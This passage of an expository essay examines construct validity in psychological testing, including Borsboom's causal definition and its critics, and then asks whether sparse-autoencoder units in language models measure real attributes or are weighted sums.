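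Schimmack would write the nomological network as a *structural equation model*, a set of equations linking latent variables to one another and to their indicators, like the MIMIC model but often larger. To write the equations, researchers have to state what they expect, and data can then contradict those expectations. In his view, the "network models" in which symptoms directly affect one another are not nomological networks, because they contain no constructs apart from the measures.

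The measurement theorist Michael Kane doubts that most areas of research have enough theory to fill in such a model. Schimmack concedes that this may be true of educational testing, but thinks psychology has usable causal theories of attitudes, personality and well-being. The theories Meehl (1990) had in mind give little support to Schimmack's view, because they were too weak to predict a number and implied only that one group would score higher than another or that a correlation would not be zero.

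### Too many attributes fit

Borsboom argues that a network of such weak laws can't identify what a test measures. Suppose a theory predicts that more intelligent people have more general knowledge and commit fewer crimes, and an IQ test correlates at 0.5 with a general knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison. These results fit the theory, but they would fit equally well if the test measured anything else that is associated with more knowledge and less crime, such as years of schooling or a liking for books.

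Adding more laws of the same kind mainly helps rule out attributes unrelated to intelligence. Such an attribute might have an even chance of matching each predicted direction, in which case ten independent predictions would eliminate all but about one in a thousand. But the serious rivals are related to intelligence. People with more schooling tend to score higher on intelligence tests, so schooling is likely to match most of the ten predictions. A single case where schooling and intelligence lead to different predictions would be more useful. For example, if the test measures only schooling, pupils with the same schooling should not differ reliably on it.

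Cronbach and Meehl knew that psychology's networks were full of gaps. They wrote that psychologists would be able to say what anxiety is once they knew all the laws involving it, and that its meaning would stay vague until then. Borsboom thinks the problem is worse than vagueness, because if "intelligence" means whatever has certain relations to knowledge and crime, and many attributes have those relations, the word doesn't pick out any one of them.

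His other objection would apply even to a complete network. A term's meaning differs from its reference, the thing it stands for. "The morning star" and "the evening star" differ in meaning but both refer to Venus, and "the largest prime number" has a clear meaning but refers to nothing. A nomological network can likewise give "intelligence" a meaning without showing that the term refers to anything in people.

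Borsboom traces this approach to the logical positivists, philosophers who wanted to use theoretical terms without claiming that unobservable things exist. On their view, he says, a test could measure attitudes to nuclear energy even if attitudes did not exist. He also objects that the standard is too demanding, because a psychologist should be able to suspect that an IQ test measures intelligence before anyone has worked out the laws of intelligence.

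### Hypothetical constructs and intervening variables

Both objections are stronger if validity consists in matching the network than if the match is only evidence about a real attribute. Cronbach and Meehl can be read either way. Their claim that a network implicitly defines a construct supports a positivist reading. But they also describe a construct as an attribute "assumed to be reflected in test performance" and defend constructs that are "evidenced by performance but distinct from it", which supports a realist one. Schimmack takes "reflected" to mean that the construct is a latent variable and the scores are its effect indicators. Borsboom himself notes that early readers disagreed, with Harold Bechtoldt discussing a positivist version of construct validity and Jane Loevinger a realist one.

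Seven years earlier, MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) had distinguished two kinds of theoretical term. An *intervening variable* names a quantity that researchers calculate from observations. Their main example is Clark Hull's "habit strength", which combines the number of rewards an animal has had, the size of the reward, and two measures of timing. If the animal's responses follow Hull's equation, habit strength exists in the trivial sense that the equation holds. Anyone who accepts the data must then accept habit strength, just as anyone who accepts the components and weights of a composite must accept the total.

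A *hypothetical construct*, such as the electron, adds a claim that some unobserved thing or process exists. That claim could be false even if every observed law held. MacCorquodale and Meehl meant existence in the ordinary sense, as when people say that Singapore exists. *Deconstructing, reconstructing, preserving Paul E Meehl's legacy of construct validity* places this distinction in a longer dispute over whether psychological explanations refer to physical causes or to "useful fictions".

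MacCorquodale and Meehl also expected a hypothetical construct to be compatible with the findings of neighbouring sciences. Freud described libido as flowing and getting dammed up, but the nervous system has no pipes for it to flow through. Researchers who know enough about the brain can use this requirement to reject constructs that correlations between tests can't rule out.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955) said they had no space to analyse how the distinction between intervening variables and hypothetical constructs applied to construct validity, and they allowed for constructs of both kinds. A researcher who reports that her data fit a nomological network should therefore say which kind she means. The fit may be all she needs for an intervening variable, but for a hypothetical construct it is evidence that the construct exists, and that evidence is weaker the more rival accounts would also have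 fitted the data.

*Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* defends construct validation by giving up the nomological network. It treats a theory as a set of claims that together give a coherent explanation, and argues that researchers should judge theories by both how well they explain the findings and what they predict. It also separates judging a theory from validating a test. Judging explanations could help when too many candidate attributes fit the same correlations, because only one of them may explain how people solve an unfamiliar puzzle.

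An attribute that doesn't exist can't explain anyone's score. Borsboom makes a similar point about ruling out rival hypotheses, as Cronbach and Meehl did with academic aspiration. The rivals compete with the hypothesis that some real attribute produces the differences in scores. He accepts the network as a source of evidence, since a bad mismatch shows that something is wrong somewhere and a match lends the theory some support. He denies only that the match makes a test valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that validity requires the attribute to exist and variation in it to cause variation in the scores.

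## Requiring that the attribute exist and cause the scores

The definition Borsboom and colleagues gave in 2004 thus requires that the attribute exist and that it cause the scores. On this account, an IQ test is valid for intelligence if people differ in intelligence and those differences lead them to get different scores. Borsboom had given a longer version of the argument in his dissertation. He thought most researchers already believed something similar, and he credited the basic idea to Kelley, who wrote in 1927 that a test is valid if it measures what it purports to measure. He also admitted that some of the consequences contradicted every paper on validity he knew.

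### Validity and validation

The definition doesn't tell researchers how to find out whether a test is valid. Borsboom left this out on purpose because he thinks validity theorists had confused *validity*, a property of tests, with *validation*, the research that looks for it. A test can be valid before anyone has studied it, and it can be invalid despite decades of favourable studies, just as a theory can be false despite good evidence for it.

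Borsboom suspects that the many "kinds" of validity in textbooks began as names for research activities. Asking people what they think of a test came to be called "face validity", and checking whether it predicts something interesting "predictive validity". These activities have little in common, nor do the methods scientists use to measure length, blood pressure and brain size. According to Borsboom, all measurement shares only the assumption that some attribute helps cause the reading.

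An earlier attempt at a definition shows why he needed the causal condition. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, proposed that an IQ test is valid for intelligence if and only if the sentence "IQ scores measure intelligence" is true. That leaves the word "measure" to be explained, and theories of measurement explain it differently:

- In fundamental measurement theory, the numbers must reproduce relations that we can observe between people. The sentence is then false, because two people can get the same IQ with different patterns of right and wrong answers.
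- In classical test theory, a person's "true score" is the score we would expect her to get on the test. If intelligence is simply that true score, the sentence is true by definition, but so is the matching sentence for any other test.
- In a latent variable model with one latent variable, the sentence is true if expected scores rise with intelligence and depend systematically on nothing else.

Borsboom and colleagues concluded that the meaning of validity depends partly on which theory one chooses. To their surprise, this lent some support to the view that validity involves norms and values. Borsboom withdrew the conclusion in the preface to his dissertation. Requiring that the attribute cause the scores fixes what "measure" means, so the meaning of validity no longer depends on the choice of theory.

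The existence condition follows from the causal one, since an attribute that doesn't exist can't cause anything. Requiring existence also makes validity a question about what a word refers to, which is why Borsboom thinks a match with a nomological network can only be evidence of validity. Usefulness can't replace reference either. He points out that the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale comes in a big, heavy box that is very useful for hitting people on the head, but that use has no bearing on whether the test measures intelligence.

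### Why correlation is not enough

Suppose someone measures how loud thunder is, and the readings correlate perfectly with how bright the lightning looks, because both depend on the strength and distance of the electrical discharge. If validity were correlation, a microphone would be a perfectly valid instrument for measuring the lightning's brightness, which Borsboom thinks is absurd. Under the causal definition, the microphone is not valid because the brightness doesn't cause its readings. Hiding the flash behind a screen would change how bright the lightning looked but not the microphone's reading.

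The definition also covers the example of the metre stick and the rods of equal length, where there is no correlation to find. It requires only that the readings would differ if the rods did. They would, so the metre stick is as valid there as anywhere else.

Not everyone accepts that a measurement must be an effect of what it measures. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, notes that the philosophers Erik Angner and Anna Alexandrova treat happiness questionnaires as potentially valid measures of well-being, even though the answers only share a cause with well-being and are not effects of it. Such questionnaires may be useful proxies, but only to the extent that the shared cause keeps the answers in line with well-being. A drug that made people cheerful while their lives got worse would raise their happiness scores, and a researcher who took the scores as measurements of well-being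 would wrongly report an improvement.

### Why validity has no degrees

Borsboom thinks a test is either valid or not, because differences in the attribute either produce differences in the scores or they don't. How well the test measures the attribute is a separate question, which makes sense only if it measures the attribute at all. Cronbach and Meehl, by contrast, wanted researchers to state how valid a test is, and Schimmack calculates validity as a percentage.

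Suppose a score is the sum of intelligence and random error, each with a variance of 1 in the general population. Intelligence then accounts for half the variance in the scores. At a selective university, where students differ less in intelligence, its variance might be 0.25, and its share would fall to 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The share falls even though the test is the same and a one-unit difference in intelligence still makes a one-unit difference in the expected score.

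Here those two figures, 0.50 and 0.20, are also the test's reliability. Textbooks say that validity can't exceed the square root of reliability, which would be 0.71 in the general population and 0.45 at the university. Borsboom accepts this as a limit on how well a test can predict things, but not on validity. A very noisy test can still be valid. Reliability depends on validity, because a test can't measure intelligence with a certain precision unless it measures intelligence.

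He treats bias in the same way. If scores on an intelligence test also depend on familiarity with English vocabulary, and ethnic groups differ in that familiarity, the test is biased, but it may still measure intelligence. One of his examples is a gardener who judges the genetic quality of seeds by the height of the grass they produce. If someone has just mown half the lawn, height also depends on the mowing, so it is a valid measure of both seed quality and mowing. Likewise, an IQ test may be valid for intelligence and also for dyslexia, motivation and reading ability. A researcher who wants to measure only one of these has to choose people who don't differ in the others, or find a way to block the others' effects.

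This is consistent, but part of the disagreement with Schimmack is about the word "validity". His percentages are a sensible way to describe a particular test in a particular group, whatever we call them. Borsboom's stronger point is that no single number can cover everything people want from a test. Suppose that intelligence accounts for more of the variance in scores on one IQ test, but that test is biased against women, while another is noisier and unbiased. To say which is "more valid", someone has to decide how much bias to accept for a given gain in precision.

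### What latent variable models assume

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that the usual ways of using a factor model make sense only if the latent variable stands for something real. Psychologists who fit such models, however, often say that they are only summarising data.

They first argue against operationalism, the view that a latent variable is nothing more than a weighted sum of the answers. Take a test with three items, a, b and c. The sum of a and b is a different quantity from the sum of b and c, so an operationalist must say that the two pairs measure different latent variables, and can't even state the claim that all three items measure one thing. On this view, adaptive tests, which compare people on one scale after giving them different questions, would make no sense.

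They also argue from the possibility of error. Suppose that John scores 105 on an intelligence test and Jane scores 100, and that the random error in each score has a standard deviation of 5 points. With no other information about them, there is roughly a 24% chance that Jane is really the more intelligent. Latent variable models are meant for calculations like this. But if there is no fact about which of them is more intelligent, the tester can't be wrong about it, and the 24% isn't the probability of anything. Samuel Messick, whose account of validity Borsboom rejects, made the same point in 1989: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist".

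A constructivist, who regards the latent variable as a useful creation of the human mind, might reply that a "true" model is just one that fits. Borsboom and colleagues answer with two models that fit equally well, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. A researcher must assume that the second model is true to estimate the correlation between its two latent variables. If "true" means "fits", she might as well assume that the first model is true. She would then be estimating the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one.

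None of this shows that any latent variable exists, and the 2003 article doesn't claim otherwise. It cites Wood's demonstration that if people toss coins and a researcher treats the results as answers to test items, the data perfectly fit the Rasch model, a standard latent variable model for right and wrong answers, even though no ability determines how the coins land. Even if a latent variable exists, good fit may not show what kind of variable it is. A model in which people vary by degree along five personality factors implies the same means, variances and correlations as one in which people belong to six types.

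The argument therefore establishes what researchers commit themselves to when they use the model in the ordinary way. Someone who wants only a summary can avoid this commitment by calculating one without claiming to estimate people's positions, but she would then need another reason to weight the answers by their factor loadings.

### Differences between people and causes within a person

Borsboom and colleagues argue that a standard latent variable model can't support a claim that something inside a person made them do what they did, because its data come from testing many people once. People seem to make such a claim when they say that Einstein came up with *E* = *mc*² because he was extraordinarily intelligent. The model gives each person one level of intelligence, and something that doesn't vary within a person can't account for variation within that person.

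The model supports the claim that the difference in intelligence between Einstein and John caused the difference in their scores. Asking what Einstein would have scored if he had been less intelligent doesn't help much, because if we say that he would have scored lower with John's level of intelligence, we are really comparing him with John.

For height, by contrast, we know that a change in one person has the same effect as an equal difference between two people. Einstein can reach a higher shelf in platform shoes, and a taller person in his place could reach it without them. Nobody had shown this for intelligence, and it is false for some attributes. People who exercise more tend to have lower blood pressure, yet a person's blood pressure rises during exercise.

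The same problem affects the five-factor model of personality, which describes how people differ from one another. If researchers tested one woman every day for a year, her answers might vary along two or seven dimensions instead of five. The psychologist Peter Molenaar and others have shown that a model can fit a population without fitting most of its members.

Borsboom therefore defined validity using the weaker claim that *differences* in the attribute cause *differences* in the scores. He thinks this claim is also easier to believe. People argue about whether intelligence exists, but hardly anyone objects to the claim that differences in intelligence exist.

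The restriction matters to anyone who uses a test to follow a patient over time. If differences in anxiety between people cause differences in their GAD-7 totals, the questionnaire is valid for comparing people. This doesn't show that a change in anxiety caused one patient's total to fall from 15 to 8, since she may have learned to describe her feelings differently.

The weaker claim still leaves researchers to explain what happens in each person during the test, because a difference between two people can affect their answers only through those processes. The processes may differ. One person may solve puzzles by holding many pieces in mind, and another by knowing a trick that makes this unnecessary. But if researchers have no idea what happens in either person, it is hard to see why they should be confident that intelligence is the cause.

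### Tracing the response process

Borsboom and colleagues (2004) conclude that validation research should concentrate on the processes by which the attribute affects the scores, not on how the attribute relates to other attributes. A large table of correlations can't replace an account of this *response process*. Tetrad tests can provide evidence against a common cause, but they can't identify one or show how it works.

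The balance-scale task is a good example because psychologists have a detailed theory of how children solve it. A child sees a beam with weights on pegs at various distances from the centre, and has to say whether it will tip left, tip right or balance. In 1976 Robert Siegler proposed that children use one of four rules. The table shows what each rule predicts for three problems.

| Rule | Left: 4 weights on peg 2. Right: 2 on peg 3 | Left: 3 on peg 1. Right: 2 on peg 4 | Left: 3 on peg 2. Right: 3 on peg 4 |
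|---|---|---|---|
| I. Compare the number of weights | Left | Left | Balance |
| II. Compare weights, and use distance only if they are equal | Left | Left | Right |
| III. Consider both, but guess when they conflict | Guess | Guess | Right |
| IV. Multiply weight by distance | Left | Right | Right |
| *What the beam does* | *Left* | *Right* | *Right* |

In the first problem, a child who uses Rule I or II gets the right answer for a bad reason. When she moves on to Rule III, she understands more about balance but starts to guess, so she should be right only about a third of the time. Siegler found that younger children did better than older ones on problems of this kind. A theory that children simply get better at the task with age would predict the opposite.

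Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas later studied such stages with latent class analysis, which sorts people into a few unobserved groups, each with its own probability of giving each answer. If children use rules, the groups should have answer patterns like the rows of the table. Borsboom mentions this work as the sort of research likely to produce evidence of validity. The evidence is stronger here because the theory predicts which wrong answers each group will give. Finding groups would not be enough by itself, since a model with groups can be hard to tell apart from a model with continuous factors.

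In this case the attribute is the rule a child uses, and it causes her answer when she applies it. Few psychological attributes are linked so directly to the responses they are supposed to cause. Nobody has a comparable account of how anxiety leads a person to choose "more than half the days" instead of "several days".

Susan Embretson's work on spatial reasoning tests suggests how to study less obvious processes. She distinguished *construct representation*, the processes, strategies and knowledge that people use to answer the items, from *nomothetic span*, how scores correlate with other things. Borsboom wants validation to address construct representation first. For example, if people judge whether two drawings show the same object from different angles by rotating it in their minds, items that need a larger rotation should be harder or take longer. If items were harder because of complicated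 wording instead, the test would seem to depend on reading.

Evidence about items is also incomplete, because validity concerns differences between people. Everyone might be equally good at mentally rotating objects and find large turns harder, but score differently because some check their answers more carefully. The theory of the items would then be right, but the scores would measure carefulness. Researchers therefore also need to show that people who are worse at mental rotation lose more marks on the items that require more of it.

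Borsboom doubts that tests built purely to predict something will turn out to measure anything. Suppose that four items each correlate at 0.30 with an outcome. The share of the outcome's variance that they predict together is

*R*² = *kv*² / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

where *k* is the number of items, *v* is each item's correlation with the outcome, and *r* is the correlation between any two items. If the items don't correlate with one another, *R*² is 0.36. If they correlate at 0.50, it is only 0.14, because they largely repeat the same information. Someone who wants predictions will therefore prefer unrelated items, whereas effect indicators of one attribute have to correlate. The MMPI, the long personality questionnaire with the Pd scale, is his example of a test made for prediction. He doesn't deny that it is useful.

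### Whether tests or interpretations are valid

Messick and Michael Kane, the leading theorists on the other side, apply the word "valid" to the conclusions people draw from scores, not to tests. Messick defined validity as "an integrated evaluative judgment" of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. Kane focuses on the argument for an interpretation. Their view is sensible, because a test is a list of questions and contains no claims, and a reading test that is a good basis for choosing a child's next book may be a terrible basis for closing her school.

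Borsboom agrees that "valid" is an awkward word for a test, but he thinks it picks out an important property of tests, which we miss if we apply the word only to interpretations of scores. He invented a "number test" that asks people to write down a number between 70 and 130, and he interpreted the results as measuring no psychological attribute. The evidence for this interpretation is excellent, so the interpretation is valid, but the test plainly isn't.

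Messick's defenders can answer that they meant only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute". Borsboom replies that such an interpretation is correct if the test does measure the attribute, which is the property he wanted to define.

That reply works for claims about measurement, but Messick also wanted to judge actions. Borsboom argues that combining everything into one verdict hides conflicts. Suppose a medical programme selects applicants from two ethnic groups by IQ. If intelligence varies more in one group than in the other, an unbiased test will generally predict job performance by a different equation in each group. To choose the applicants who will make the best doctors, the programme might have to accept people from one group at 115 and from the other at 120. Most applicants would call that unfair, but a single cut-off would select worse doctors. He thinks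 that calling some compromise "valid" doesn't resolve this conflict.

Messick could say that this kind of case calls for an overall judgement, and someone at the medical programme does have to make one. The dispute is then mainly about whether to call that judgement "validity". It seems better to use separate words for the judgement and for whether the test measures the attribute, because a school can do harm with a test that measures well, and critics should be able to object to the harm without denying that the test measures the attribute.

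Larroulet Philippi suggests that Messick's definition is really an account of validation. If so, the two views are largely compatible, since the 2004 definition states what must be true for a test to be valid and Messick's describes how to judge the evidence for it. They still conflict on one point, because Messick, according to Borsboom, held that the concept of validity applies whether or not the attribute is real, while the 2004 definition requires it to be real.

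The definition may require less realism than it seems to. Larroulet Philippi reports an observation by the philosopher Brian Hood, who wrote about the dispute in 2009, that the definition doesn't imply that any psychological attribute exists unless we add the claim that some psychological test is valid. A sceptic could therefore accept the definition and conclude that no intelligence test is valid.

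### What it takes for an attribute to exist

A more common objection is that attributes such as intelligence are social constructions, and that the realist mistakes them for natural objects. Borsboom replies that this distinction doesn't matter for measurement. In his example, researchers count the aggressive acts of Donald Duck and Mickey Mouse in five randomly chosen minutes of film. The characters and their aggression are invented, but the researchers still assume that each character has an overall level of aggression across all the films, and that differences in this level lead to differences in the samples.

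This answers the objection, but it makes existence very easy to establish. If the total number of aggressive acts in all the films counts as an attribute, then so does a person's average answer to every possible question about worry, whether or not any state of anxiety caused the answers. It is also odd to say that the total *causes* the number in the sample, because the acts in the sample are part of the total. Edwards made the same complaint about composites and their components. The cartoon example shows that an attribute needn't be natural to be real, but it is a poor model for the claim that anxiety produces people's answers.

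Operationalists make the existence requirement even easier to meet by defining the attribute as whatever the test records. Every test is then valid for its own attribute, and no two tests can measure the same one. Elina Vessonen defends a milder version, "respectful operationalism", which lets researchers define a concept by a test if the definition respects what people ordinarily mean by the word and serves a useful purpose. A clinic could reasonably define "high anxiety" as a GAD-7 total above some number to decide whom to see first. This would leave open whether one state of anxiety produced those totals, but the clinic might not need to know.

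### How much influence is enough

Differences in height are one cause of differences in weight, which cause differences in a bathroom scale's readings. Taken literally, the definition therefore seems to make the scale a valid measure of height, though Borsboom denies that it measures height.

Larroulet Philippi develops this into a general objection. The definition doesn't say how strong the causal influence has to be. No intelligence test could meet a standard requiring that *all* differences in the attribute, and *only* those differences, affect the scores. A test with a limited number of questions can't register every small difference, and mood and motivation also affect scores.

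If any influence of the attribute on the scores is enough for validity, far too many tests count as valid. Intelligence may slightly raise people's incomes, and people with higher incomes take more holidays. A survey of leisure travel would then be a valid test of intelligence. No psychologist would use it as one, because many other things affect how often people travel.

Larroulet Philippi expects Borsboom to reply that the travel survey is valid but very bad. This follows from separating whether a test measures an attribute from how well it does so. Larroulet Philippi calls the reply legitimate but sees little point in a label that covers both the travel survey and the best available intelligence test. The label could also mislead people, who usually take "valid" as approval. Critics who now call a biased test invalid would have to call it valid but biased.

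He himself proposes that a test is valid only *for* a purpose. The Hamilton Depression Rating Scale has 17 questions, including some about sleep. It may be good enough to show that depression is more common in one region than in another. But a sleeping pill that did nothing for depression would improve people's scores, so the scale could make the pill look like an antidepressant.

Researchers could also exclude the travel survey by requiring the attribute to affect the scores by the route that their theory of the test describes. Borsboom's definition doesn't include this requirement, but it fits his emphasis on response processes. Intelligence is supposed to affect an IQ score through the way a person solves the problems, not through the holidays she can afford. The requirement would also exclude the bathroom scale as a measure of height. It wouldn't settle how strong the influence has to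 be, and researchers would need a theory of the test to judge whether it is valid.

The 2004 definition therefore works better as a minimum requirement for a test than as a guarantee of its quality. If differences in an attribute have no effect on the scores, the test doesn't measure it, however strong the correlations. If they do have an effect, a user still needs to know how large it is, which people it holds for, and what else affects the scores. Borsboom allows that an attribute may affect the scores in one population and not in another. An intelligence test, for example, doesn't measure the intelligence of people who can't read the questions.

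### Composites and networks of symptoms

The definition excludes composites. Borsboom says that socioeconomic status (SES), calculated from salary, education and neighbourhood, is "not, properly speaking, measured but constructed", and he calls the procedure *indexing*. There can be good reasons to include one component and leave out another, but they are reasons of convention and usefulness. Validity still matters for each component. A question about annual income is valid if differences in people's incomes cause differences in what they report, and someone can check this against payslips.

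Causal indicators fail for a different reason, which is that they record causes of the attribute rather than its effects. For example, losing a job can cause stress, whereas a person's answer to a question about how tense they feel might be an effect of it.

Borsboom still says on the Publications page of his website that validity should be defined by a causal relation between an attribute and test scores. His 2016 article with Lisa Wijsen, "Frankenstein's validity monster", is subtitled "The value of keeping politics and science separated". But much of his later work concerns the idea that many psychological constructs are networks of variables that affect one another. In his network theory of mental disorders, a disorder arises from interactions between symptoms. For example, a person sleeps badly, is tired the next day, can't concentrate at work, and lies awake worrying about it.

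This is consistent with realism, because the definition specifies what would have to be true for a questionnaire to measure depression and leaves open whether it is true. If no single state produces the symptoms, a PHQ-9 total doesn't measure one. The separate answers can still be valid, since sleeping badly may well cause a person to report that she sleeps badly. The total would then be a composite of nine measurements. A researcher who wanted to claim that it measures something more, such as how strongly the symptoms sustain one another, would have to show that this property exists and that differences in it change the total.

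## Deciding whether a neural-network feature is a common cause or a weighted sum

An SAE unit's value and a PHQ-9 total are each calculated from several observed quantities, and both raise the question of whether they measure anything beyond those quantities. The question is harder for an SAE because it has two equations, one that looks like the equation for effect indicators and one that looks like the equation for a composite.

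### The two halves of an SAE

For a single token, let x be the network's list of activations and f the list of values that the SAE units take. One half of the SAE, the *encoder*, calculates the units from the activations:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

Each unit has its own list of weights, in W_enc, and its own constant, called a *bias*, in b_enc. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The other half, the *decoder*, rebuilds the activations from the units:

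x ≈ W_dec f + b_dec

Each unit has a *direction* in W_dec, which gives the amount it adds to each activation when its value rises by 1.

With an error term for whatever the decoder gets wrong, its equation is x = W_dec f + b_dec + error. Apart from the constant, this has the same form as y = Λη + ε, with directions in place of loadings and units in place of the construct. The encoder resembles the equation for a composite, c = w′x, with a constant added and negative totals set to zero.

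An SAE only partly matches factor analysis. Unlike factor analysis, it normally has more units than there are activations, and its training doesn't assume that the errors are uncorrelated. With so many units, many different combinations could rebuild the same activations, and the pressure to keep few units active at once is the main constraint on the choice between them.

Take one unit and three neurons with activations of 2, 1 and 0.5. If the unit's weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 and its bias is −0.5, its value, or *reading*, is

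0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1.2

Suppose the unit's direction is (1.5, 0.9, 0.3) and b_dec is zero. The decoder multiplies the direction by 1.2 and gets (1.8, 1.08, 0.36), which is close to the original activations.

Now suppose a researcher raises only the first activation, to 3. The reading rises to 1.8, while the other activations stay at 1 and 0.5. Changing one component changed the total, as it would in a composite. If the unit were a common cause of all three activations, the same rise in the unit should have raised the second activation by 0.54 and the third by 0.18. The decoder's reconstruction, now (2.7, 1.62, 0.54), does include those increases, but it exists only in the SAE, and the network's own activations are still 3, 1 and 0.5.

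### The reading and its target

The unit could still measure an attribute even though it is a weighted sum. A GAD-7 total behaves in the same way. If someone takes a patient's completed form and changes her answer about worrying from 1 to 3, her total rises by 2 and her other six answers stay the same. This isn't evidence against anxiety causing people's answers, because the total is a composite of the answers whatever produced them.

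A judge therefore has to separate the reading from its *target*, the attribute it is supposed to detect. For the doubt unit, the reading might be 1.2, and the target might be doubt expressed in the text or a state of the network that stands for doubt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar separation by treating the directions in an SAE's decoder as candidate estimates of the network's feature directions. It says that matching active units to the network's features needs further evaluation.

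Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, likewise point out that nobody observes the units' values directly, because the encoder infers them from activations. Their analysis helps explain why a unit's weights can differ from its direction. For example, suppose that at full strength, feature A adds (1, 0) to the activations of two neurons and feature B adds (0.6, 0.8). With both present, the activations are (1.6, 0.8). Using A's direction as the weights would give a reading of 1.6 for A, which is too high because B also raises the first neuron. Weights of 1 and −0.75 give the correct reading, 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.

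The second neuron has a weight of −0.75 even though A has no effect on it, so the weights don't show how a feature affects the neurons. The same is true in factor analysis, where the best weights for estimating someone's position on a factor generally differ from the loadings.

Costa and Tolooshams found a similar pattern in SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model. When the encoder's weights were free to differ from the decoder's, units that were often strongly active together tended to have overlapping decoder directions, yet one unit's direction had little effect on the other's reading. So an encoder can largely separate units whose directions overlap. This doesn't establish that either unit has a real target, and Costa and Tolooshams say their measure of overlap doesn't by itself imply that units are meaningful or have causal effects.

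### Three kinds of indicator

The indicators of anxiety on the GAD-7 are the seven answers. For the doubt unit, the indicators could be the activations, the words in the passage, or what the language model does after reading it.

The activations are the natural choice of indicators, because the encoder adds them up. If the target is doubt in the text, they could be effect indicators, since the network calculates them from the text. But if the target is the strength of a direction in those activations, it can't cause them, because it consists of them. A common cause must be distinct from the activations, such as the text or a state in an earlier layer.

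If the target is a state of the network, words such as "perhaps" and "unsure" are causes of it, much as losing a job is a cause of stress. They don't have to occur in the same passages, and a list of them wouldn't fully determine the state, because a sarcastic tone might change it too. The disturbance term, ζ, would include the effect of sarcasm.

The model's subsequent behaviour could provide effect indicators. A state that represents doubt might make the model more likely to say that the writer is unsure, to describe the passage as hesitant, and to continue it with another cautious sentence. These behaviours should then correlate across many passages, and a researcher could test their tetrads using passages in place of people. The behaviours as effects and the words as causes would form a MIMIC model. The researcher can also change one word and run the network again, whereas a psychologist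 can't remove a divorce from someone's year and observe the result.

### Changing the size of the dictionary

Researchers call the set of units in an SAE its *dictionary* and choose its size. By varying the size, they can test the effect of dropping and reweighting indicators, which matters less for a set of effect indicators than for a composite. Training an SAE of a different size adds or removes units and gives the remaining ones new weights. If the units correspond to something in the network, most of them should still appear.

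In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 units, trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2 Small. They inserted units from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call *stitching*. If the smaller SAE then reconstructed the activations more accurately, the new units had added information the smaller SAE lacked. If it reconstructed them less accurately, the new units had probably duplicated information it already had.

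They couldn't test every combination, so they sorted the units by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. Of the 1,536 units in one SAE, 657 had a similarity below 0.7 with every unit in the 768-unit SAE. Adding these 657 units to the smaller SAE cut its squared error by almost 10%. One of these units responded to the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3.

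Leask and colleagues conclude that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. This is a good reason not to treat a small dictionary as a full list of what the network represents, but it isn't evidence against the units already in it. A short questionnaire can still measure something even if it omits things that a longer one covers. The 657 unmatched units also don't show that the old ones disappeared. The larger SAE has 768 extra units, all of which could be unmatched even if every old unit remained unchanged.

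To find out whether old units survive, researchers have to start with the smaller SAE and look for its units in larger ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) did this in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units. At the same threshold of 0.7, about 70% of the directions in the 4,096-unit SAEs had a match in all five larger SAEs.

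Peng and colleagues also trained SAEs of one size on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, depending on the pair of collections. When they ran the same comparison on principal components, which are weighted sums chosen to capture the most variance, at most 15% matched, and usually almost none did. This is some evidence that SAE directions depend less on the particular texts than an ordinary composite does, although in most comparisons a large share of the directions did not match.

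The evidence is mixed on whether SAEs of the same size trained on the same data learn the same features. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of units, but Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs that differed only in their random starting point learned different features.

### Units made of other units

A unit that survives may still be a combination of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six units can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine units can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. Because training rewards SAEs for activating few units, a large SAE may learn "blue square" even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

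To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE, called a *meta-SAE*, on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 units and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split the original SAE's unit for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The researchers showed a language model the descriptions of a unit's pieces and asked it to pick the matching unit from five. The language model was right 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

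This suggests that the Einstein direction is partly a sum of more general directions. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the unexplained part may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. A plain sum of most of those general directions would also be high for Max Planck, so it would be a poor measure of whether a text mentions Einstein.

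Finding pieces is also weak evidence, because an SAE returns units from almost any data. Stronger evidence is that the pieces closely resembled units of smaller SAEs trained directly on the network's activations. When Leask and colleagues replaced the pieces with the most similar of those units, the reconstruction became only slightly worse.

They conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete set of indivisible units, so they advise choosing a size to suit the task. That is sensible if the units are composites, just as a ministry can choose a formula for its budget. However, they studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they are uncertain whether indivisible units exist.

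Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They think many of these combinations appear because an SAE has too few units or can't activate enough of them at once. As an example, the table shows how often the most general unit for the prefix "a" was active for three narrower prefixes.

| Units in the SAE | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

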